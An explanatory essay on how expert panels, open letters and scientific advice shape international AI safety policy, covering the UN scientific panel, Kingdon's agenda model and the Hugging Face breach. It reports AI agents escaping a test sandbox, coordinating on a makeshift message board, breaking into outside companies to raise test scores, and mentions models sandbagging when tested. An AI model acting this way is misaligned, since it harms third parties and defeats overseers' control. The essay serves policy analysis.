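# How independent experts and scientific panels influence international cooperation on AI safety

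## Who the experts are and how advice reaches governments

On 1 July 2026, a panel of 40 scientists and other specialists told the world's governments that safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The United Nations had assembled the panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, from every region of the world and planned to present its findings to governments in Geneva the following week. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) stressed that the members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution.

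The panel is part of a wider effort. Since 2023, researchers, expert panels and campaigners have tried to persuade governments, including rivals, to act together on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Their advice is not binding, so any influence they have depends on being believed.

### Who does what

An independent expert is a researcher or specialist who advises in a personal capacity. Some testify or publish alone, and some sign joint texts. Reuters reported one such joint appeal on 13 October 2026 in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. Signatories of a letter can act quickly and ask for whatever they like, but readers learn only how many people signed, not how many saw the draft and declined.

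A scientific panel works more slowly. An authority appoints its members, who review existing research and report to governments. According to the UN, the General Assembly established the UN's panel on 26 August 2025. An older group writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reports over 100 contributing experts, plus an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative. Both groups aim to inform policy decisions without recommending any. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker corroboration than agreement between unconnected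 groups would be.

The organisers of unofficial talks choose the participants, topic and venue. Participants in a Track II dialogue all come from outside government, while a Track 1.5 dialogue also includes some officials. In March 2024, Western and Chinese AI scientists met in Beijing to discuss red lines, the AI behaviours or uses that should be off limits whatever their benefits. In *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), Chatham House took the meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete.

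Advocacy groups openly campaign for particular policies, so readers should not expect their statements to weigh evidence as a panel's report should. On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, in its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), joined CeSIA and The Future Society in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The same day, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute to what leaders had said at the UN. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions.

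Company scientists know frontier systems best because they build and test them, but they may risk their jobs by speaking out. Nine national leaders and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. In the text published on Government.nl, policymakers promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

The advice goes to ministers, diplomats and the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Some of these institutes have changed their names, and their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An institute is often the only recipient in its government with the skill to check what the experts wrote.

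### Why governments look outside

Most countries cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves, and ministries outside the United States and China have few domestic experts to consult. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that even many advanced economies lack the necessary expertise. According to counts it cited, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of these models.

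Even a well-staffed government relies largely on what companies disclose. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests of their own products, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Expert panels that review published research have no more access to unreleased models than governments do. The panel described one method that trains a classifier on a model's internal activity to tell whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators can run this check on closed models only if companies give them deeper access.

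Rivalry also makes it harder for governments to trust each other's safety claims. If American officials call a Chinese model dangerous, or the reverse, each side has a stake in the answer and neither can easily inspect the other's systems. The two countries also define safety differently. Chatham House contrasted the human-centric, risk-based approach of Canada, the US, the UK and the EU with that of China, which defines risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Scientists from several countries can together describe the technology more credibly than any one of their governments, partly because they are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than politicians. But Chatham House warned that some scientists bring their own politics to the work, and that policymakers can co-opt "independent" expertise or blame it when that suits them.

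### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. The UN panel calls this the evidence dilemma, and it involves two problems. In an explainer on the panel's report, UN News (2026) described data that become sufficient only after the technology has moved on. Faster reporting helps keep evidence from going out of date in this way. The panel's own worry was that by the time the data are sufficient, it might be too late to make the decision at all. Faster reporting does not help with this if a harm must occur before there is clear evidence of it.

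Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. The panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three to eight times over in the year between annual reports, so the panel also publishes short thematic briefs. The first covered an incident in summer 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) dates the hack to between May and July and the brief to 21 September, which is fast for a committee of 40 but still after the event.

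Acting early is also risky. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argued that AI policy without a solid scientific basis is liable to collapse and need rebuilding. The dilemma therefore doesn't resolve whether to regulate now, and people on either side can cite it. The UN panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and pointed to harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

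### Epistemic communities

The best-known theory of how experts move governments is more than thirty years old. The political scientist Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, opening a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, asked how officials who do not understand the technical side of a problem can know what their own country's interest is. His answer was that they turn to specialists for advice. Those specialists may belong to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

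1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problem and of how possible policies would change the outcome.
3. Notions of validity, the criteria by which they weigh and accept knowledge in their field.
4. A common policy enterprise: practices that they direct at a set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

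Haas expected such a community to matter under two conditions. The first is uncertainty, either because a state's success depends heavily on what other states choose or because an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Political instinct is little use in these cases, and officials want to know how a physical or social process works. The second is that officials ask the experts for information and give them responsibility. The experts' influence lasts if members of the community gain standing inside ministries and international secretariats. It can also spread, because a government that has revised its view of its own interest may then try to influence other governments.

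He also cautioned that how far states follow experts depends strongly on how power is distributed among those states. He concluded from a study in the same volume, on the economists who planned the post-war economic settlement, that experts had been able to agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics.

Uncertainty about AI is abundant and officials are asking for advice, as Haas's conditions require, but AI researchers fit his definition less well because they share only some beliefs. Velasco and colleagues wrote that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI is or what impact it can have. Findings differ even on effects that economists can already measure. The UN panel reported a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Danish data. Standards of validity are also weak, because a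 model may have memorised a test's answers, or may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Researchers disagree publicly, and sometimes bitterly, about catastrophic risk, with some treating loss of human control as a serious prospect and others as speculation. The panel's wording allows for such disagreement, since members affirm a "broad consensus" and need not endorse every point.

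A smaller group inside the field comes closer to a community in Haas's sense. When the September brief was released, Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, which is a causal belief as Haas uses the term. The 400 or so researchers who wrote in October had a policy aim. And a community may not need to be very united. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American specialists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against shared rivals, yet they still played a key part in spreading the idea. Officials can mistake one faction for the whole discipline, so it is worth checking whether a panel includes any known dissenters.

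Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Such studies can show how experts succeeded once, but they can't reliably show how often experts fail.

### Independence in three directions

Nearly every body in this field calls itself independent. This can mean independent of governments, of companies and funders, or of whoever convened the experts, and a panel can be independent of one but tied to another.

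Expert panels differ in how much control governments have over the text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary line by line. Velasco and colleagues credit this process with winning political support but suspect that it also softens the text. The International AI Safety Report's writers had full discretion over its content, although governments nominated the advisory panel. Governments probably feel less bound by a report when its writers have more freedom.

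A panel's independence from companies and funders depends on who pays for it, who employs its members and who controls the data. Voluntary donors may influence a panel's priorities or timetable, as Velasco and colleagues noted of the IPCC's mixed funding. Industry holds most of the knowledge, so excluding it altogether would leave a panel less well informed. Velasco and colleagues recommend drawing on what private firms know while guarding against conflicts of interest, though this is difficult in practice.

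Dependence on the convening body is the easiest kind to miss. The UN panel states that its report does not represent the views of the United Nations and that it had full discretion over the content. Yet the report starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale, and suggests that an AI fund proposed by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, may help. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), the sort of advice that the panel's mandate bars it from giving. *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (WAM, 2026) reports that the panel met in November alongside a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that Guterres co-chaired. There he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks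 worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026). None of this is evidence that the UN altered a finding, but the UN has its own policy on AI, and a minister who hears "the UN panel" may not distinguish that policy from the panel's findings.

### From warning to joint action

Advice usually starts as a warning. A focusing event, such as an accident, can speed up agenda-setting, the process that determines which problems receive governments' serious attention. Someone then sets up a panel to write an assessment. Meanwhile, scientists from rival countries may be talking unofficially. Someone must then turn whatever the experts agree on into a proposal that a government could adopt, and take it to summits, the UN and the safety institutes. States may or may not then act together. To find out whether the experts influenced the outcome, analysts use process tracing, which involves checking each step between the supposed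 cause and the decision.

The message can change each time someone passes it on. The UN panel wrote about the length of certain software tasks. On the day the panel released its report, a Reuters story turned this into a much broader claim about AI's "task complexity". The Straits Times ran the story as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

| Date | Event | Source |
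|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley summit commission a scientific report on AI safety | Bengio and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Western and Chinese scientists discuss red lines in Beijing | Chatham House |
| May 2024 | The report's interim edition appears at the Seoul summit | Chatham House |
| September 2024 | In the Global Digital Compact, governments commit to a UN scientific panel on AI | United Nations |
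| August 2025 | The General Assembly establishes the panel | United Nations |
| September 2025 | Campaigners launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN | AI Safety Connect |
| February 2026 | The second full International AI Safety Report appears | Bengio and colleagues |
| July 2026 | The UN panel releases its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations |
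| September 2026 | The panel issues its first thematic brief, on AI agents | Global Issues |
| October 2026 | Around 400 researchers call for an international body to enforce safety standards | Reuters |
| 9 November 2026 | Nine national leaders and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration | Government.nl |
| 23 November 2026 | The Bridgetown summit ends with a call to action on AI safety | Xinhua |

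The stages do not always come in order. Campaigners were asking for red lines about ten months before the UN panel published its first report. The last two rows also do not amount to joint action by the countries that matter most. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN panel, and neither was among the Paris signatories on 9 November. Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, described the Bridgetown text as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

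## Getting AI risk onto governments' agendas

Experts can only advise a government that is paying attention, and ministers give serious attention to only a few problems at a time. The American political scientist John Kingdon wrote the standard account of how some problems get that attention over others, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over several years, he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US government about what was occupying them.

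### Three streams and a window

Kingdon described three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. Statistics or a focusing event can persuade them. In the proposal stream, specialists draft and criticise ideas, often for years before anyone in office wants one. The ideas that last are workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood, turnover among officials and pressure from organised interests.

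Occasionally the streams meet and a policy window opens. Kingdon found that these windows close quickly. The people who use them, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, attach a proposal they already have to a problem that is getting attention. Windows can open on schedule, with an election or a summit, or unexpectedly, with a disaster.

The model fits almost any success after the fact, so it is more useful for identifying in advance which stream is missing. The blogger gabsherm applied it to AI in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* and found plenty of testimony and draft legislation, but very little work on how researchers should communicate once a crisis opens a window. Being ready for a window may also not be enough. Policy groups worked hard to use the attention that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but two years later Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged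 that the window had been too small for their ambitions.

### What experts can do in each stream

In the problem stream, experts can turn a general worry into something specific that an official can cite. After the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reconstructed what OpenAI's agents had done. Experts can also say in advance which measurements would reveal a problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that AI companies could report, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress so much that years of it would happen in months or less.

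In the proposal stream, experts have to start work before anyone asks for it. When AI company employees called in July 2026 for an international slowdown to be made possible, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already published a plan for one. But the group then decided that domestic rules might have to come first, and it had none ready. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent most of a week writing some for *How to pace the US frontier*, and admitted that none was as well thought through as the older plan. Proposals also need a legal check. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, competing labs that agree to slow down could be accused of restricting output under US antitrust law, so they may need the government to take part or Congress to protect them.

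Experts have the least control over politics. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A panel can't produce results like these, though it can time a report to follow them. Advocacy groups can try to shift public opinion directly. One group, Irreplaceable, has launched a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development, borrowing from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. An independent expert who joined it might gain an audience but lose their reputation for neutrality.

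Some advocates think the field wrongly puts research ahead of advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that an extra hour of advocacy does more good than an extra hour of research, and notes that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. That is a reason to seek more meetings, but officials will still ask what exactly they should do.

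### Framing and venue

Framing means choosing which aspect of a risk to emphasize. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that the UK changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Other governments start from different concerns. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with those priorities, but that it would be hard to do so and still convince constituents that the bills addressed all their concerns.

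The choice of venue determines who takes part and who has the power to act. The 2023 Bletchley summit included China, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and six other countries that belonged to none of the usual groups of rich economies, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a much smaller venue in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the two governments to take up the subject in their own AI dialogue. Within a legislature, committees often compete over the venue. Lau and colleagues relayed a report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

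### Five public statements

An open letter takes less effort than any other way of bringing a problem to policymakers' attention, and AI researchers have signed several since 2023. Organisers need to verify the names. When the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in March 2023, some of the people listed denied having signed, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

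Signature counts should also be dated, because they can rise after launch. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) had more than 800 signatories at launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and over 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter by AI company employees, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The launch-day list included 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, according to a copy that akrolsmir posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

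| Date | Organisers and signatories | Number | Request | First government response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute; technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk | Over 1,000 at launch | AI labs should pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No government imposed a pause | ITPro |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety; AI scientists and company heads | Over 350 at launch | The world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | The British prime minister said his government was looking at it very carefully | Center for AI Safety |
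| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute; scientists, religious leaders and public figures of left and right | Over 800 at launch, later over 50,000 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in | None documented; no government adopted the prohibition | The Nation Thailand, Center for AI Safety |
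| 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 by 2 August | The US government should support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development | None documented at launch | SiliconANGLE, Willison |
| September 2026 | Researchers at universities, think tanks and companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic | 22 authors | Policymakers should gain visibility into the automation of AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for one | None documented | Chan and colleagues |

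### A short text or a precise one

Organisers of an open letter usually give up some content to gain signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the AI commentator Zvi identified choices that widened support for the July 2026 letter. The drafters asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and left out the full scale of the dangers that some signatories fear.

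As a result, people with different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether one would ever be necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* said in a subheading that the signatories don't actually agree with each other. The list also doesn't show what the typical employee thinks. In a count that Zvi reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, signatories made up about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its lab DeepMind.

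Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants much stronger language, reviewed the letter clause by clause and objected that "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing today's security failures or stopping future AI from replacing humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and thought the ambiguity was worth accepting to get the signatures. But officials can claim that almost any action satisfies a vague request. The US government could cite the dialogue with China that it announced in September, or the voluntary safety accord it signed with companies that month, as what the employees wanted.

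Chan and colleagues instead suggested measures that an official could turn into draft rules: standard reports to governments on AI research automation, outside evaluation of systems before companies use them internally, and ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. Although only 22 people had to agree on the text, they framed most measures as things policymakers "should consider" and did not specify how capable a system must be before the strictest rules apply.

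A short text can be specific. The October 2025 statement is a single sentence, and anyone can check whether a government has complied with it. Five Nobel laureates signed it, but it calls for a total ban, so it contains very little that a minister who only partly agrees could use. Organisers who want both attention and usable detail can publish a short letter and have a longer proposal ready to follow. In 2026 the detailed proposals for domestic rules came a week after the letter, which was late for anyone in Congress who had already begun drafting.

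### From the 2023 letters to Bletchley

The British government published its white paper on AI in March 2023, on the day the pause letter made news. In it, ministers promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", as ITPro reported. Because it came too early to be a reply to the letter, the white paper is a good record of British policy before the public warnings could have had any effect.

On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Six days later, all three signed the extinction-risk statement. Sunak responded that the government was looking at it very carefully and that he would raise it on his visit to the United States. The UK announced the summit during that visit, in the second week of June. Sunak also reportedly planned to argue for a London-based AI watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Improve the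 News' *Britain to host first global AI safety summit*.

Sunak's own words show that the statement got his attention, but the evidence that this led to the summit is mainly the order of events. Eight days is a short time to conceive and announce a summit, so officials may already have had one in mind, and Sunak was listening to the company heads before they signed anything. The proposed watchdog would have given London a leading role, which suggests another motive. Cheung's study supports the broader claim that a sense of crisis changed British policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one letter. The pause letter's effect would be especially hard to isolate because it was published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

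Participants at Bletchley in November discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI's spread through society. The subject of the May statement had therefore reached an official agenda within six months, but no government had taken up the pause.

Governments' attention to AI risk did not last. By early 2025 the same series of meetings had become the Paris "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* lists possible reasons for the shift, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition. Experts had little influence over these, as is usual with the politics stream.

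### The Hugging Face breach as a focusing event

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents to cybersecurity tasks, each isolated from the others. The agents set up a makeshift message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and got onto the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. Hundreds of them joined the attack, apparently to improve their test scores. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Specialists who had warned of loss of control for years could now cite a case with a named victim.

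Lawmakers acted before the letter writers did. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Sweezy (2026), in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, explained that the Department of Homeland Security would hold this power. Both reporters tied the bill to the breach. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably already had a draft or at least an idea, much as Kingdon would have expected.

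The breach is less closely linked to "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, than the dates suggest. The letter does not mention it, and Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause on 4 June, weeks before the disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it pointed to its own earlier research. At least one signatory from OpenAI did cite "recent events" as a reason for his support, so the breach may have led some people to sign, and it gave reporters a reason to cover the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His account is evidence of a company's access to government, but it provides little evidence about the influence of independent experts.

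Later proposals drew on the letter. Lifland and colleagues opened their August proposals by quoting its request, and the Center for American Progress used the letter's title phrase in September.

The best-documented case of a warning affecting a lawmaker began in early September, when Jacob Coxon quit his job as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. That same week Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley referred to such warnings in his letter to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Hawley also complained that the company had given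 the outside investigators too little information. So the researchers shaped what Hawley asked, though the breach alone was reason enough for an inquiry.

A focusing event makes officials look for a remedy but does not determine which one they choose. Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Altman declined to attend, and senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Others had already put forward different remedies after the hack: the kill switch, a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on 12 September to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, and a lawsuit asking a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's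 computers without permission.

The breach's effect on diplomacy between governments is harder to trace. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) credits fear of catastrophic risk with putting AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's September meeting. But IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the two governments had resumed official AI talks in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach may have raised AI's priority, but it can't explain why the talks restarted. The White House's 29 September accord with six companies covers audits and oversight but creates no enforceable federal requirements.

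Trump still opposed binding controls. At the November APEC summit he said the US rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. In early December, AP reported that several bills and discussion drafts were circulating in Congress, some with bipartisan support, but that there was no clear consensus on which ideas might become law. In under five months, the breach and the warnings had led to hearings, bills and much attention, but no binding federal rule.

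### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested some of the assumptions behind these campaigns through three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants worried more about these present harms throughout. A sample this large would probably have revealed a large distracting effect, but reading headlines in a survey is a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

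Campaigners also need to know whether talk of extinction moves people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that it has not produced sustained mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a message can raise concern without getting anyone to write to a legislator. Two of the named authors work for an advocacy foundation, so an independent replication would be useful.

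The best evidence on the effect of expert agreement itself comes from climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change (2024)* reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their analysis in advance) with 10,527 people recruited online. Some read that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The basic message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.52). It changed beliefs about climate change itself by only about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists agree it is a crisis had no further effect.

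Consensus statements on AI will probably have less effect than those on climate change, because AI experts agree far less than climate scientists do. Even in the climate case, learning what scientists thought didn't make people want the government to do more. Statements may have more effect on officials, whom experimenters have studied separately, than on voters.

### Objections and replies

Many critics suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI are good advertising for the companies that sell it. OpenAI helped word the July letter, which gives this suspicion some support. Rules on pacing could also protect the leading firms from rivals. Chan and colleagues, several of whom work for AI companies, warned that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. But Coxon gave up his job to speak, and Bengio and Hinton, who work mainly at universities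 and research institutes, have signed similar warnings. A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, so a more telling test is whether the company will accept binding rules and outside inspection. AP reported in December that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would tolerate.

The objection about present harms came up at Bletchley. In *AlgorithmWatch's AI Safety Summit*, the advocacy group complained that the organisers had concentrated on hypothetical futures while workers in Kenya earned $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT. Defenders of the focus on extreme risk reply that both concerns can coexist, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support them on public opinion. But AlgorithmWatch was objecting to how governments spend their time, which a survey of the public can't measure, and a two-day summit can cover only so many subjects. RUSI's *What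 Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues more convincingly that the UN, the OECD and other bodies were already working on the wider issues and Bletchley filled a gap, though this is reassuring only if ministers give those bodies comparable attention.

People may also tire of repeated warnings. Governments' interest fell between 2023 and early 2025, although elections and competition with China could explain the decline without any fatigue. The climate experiment provides more direct, if only suggestive, evidence, since its messages worked better on people who had heard them less often. The usual reply is that attention returned in 2026, after AI agents broke out of a test that summer. By November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, was asking how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers would need. She was reposting an essay in which Alexandr Wang,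 Meta's chief AI officer, warned about systems that Meta was still building.

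## Setting up an independent scientific panel

An independent scientific panel tells governments what the evidence shows. The people who set it up decide much about it before its members first meet, including what the panel may write about, who picks the members and who can see a list of their other employers.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, offered three tests of whether scientific advice is likely to make a difference:

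- Salience: the advice bears on a decision that someone actually has to make.
- Credibility: the evidence and arguments meet scientific standards.
- Legitimacy: the people affected regard the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their differing values and interests.

"Knowledge systems for sustainable development" (Cash et al., 2003) found that the relevance, credibility and legitimacy of scientific advice are so closely linked that improving one usually weakens another. If governments can edit a panel's report, for instance, ministries may accept it more readily, but researchers may suspect that someone removed the awkward parts. A brief on an incident is most useful while officials are still deciding what to do, which is also when the fewest people have had time to check it.

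Four bodies have handled these trade-offs differently: the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel, the IPCC and a new scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, is the usual point of comparison for the others. The European Commission appointed the EU panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026.

### Mandate

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, calls for one summary report a year from the UN panel on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, plus thematic briefs when the panel considers them necessary. The panel's work must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so it cannot make recommendations. Its scope is limited to non-military uses, which excludes some of the systems that rival governments have most reason to fear from each other.

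The ban on recommendations came up at the launch in July, when a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work very politicised and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, argued that withholding recommendations makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The ban gives the panel more legitimacy but less salience, because an official who has to decide next month whether to require pre-release testing gets facts from the panel but no recommendation.

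The EU panel has a narrower subject and more power. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) sought experts to advise on which general-purpose models carry systemic risk and to help develop ways of evaluating them. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains how this works:

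1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the law's criteria for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" in question if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.
2. The panel sends the Commission's AI Office an alert with its reasons, the relevant facts and the company's contact details.
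3. The AI Office can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the company.
4. The Commission may designate the model as a systemic risk, which obliges the company to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A third of the members can also authorise a request for information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse to pass it on. The experts can therefore start a process, but officials decide what happens next. Advice of this kind is highly salient because it goes to officials with the legal power to act. That power also gives companies more reason to contest who sits on the panel, and it extends only as far as EU law.

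### Who nominates and who appoints

Governments readily agreed that big technology companies should not influence the UN panel, but they disagreed about their own role. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and at least a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. The Global North (the richer countries) strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke knows the dispute from one side, having represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He still acknowledges risks in both positions, because too much government involvement can compromise a panel's science and complete isolation can leave its findings irrelevant.

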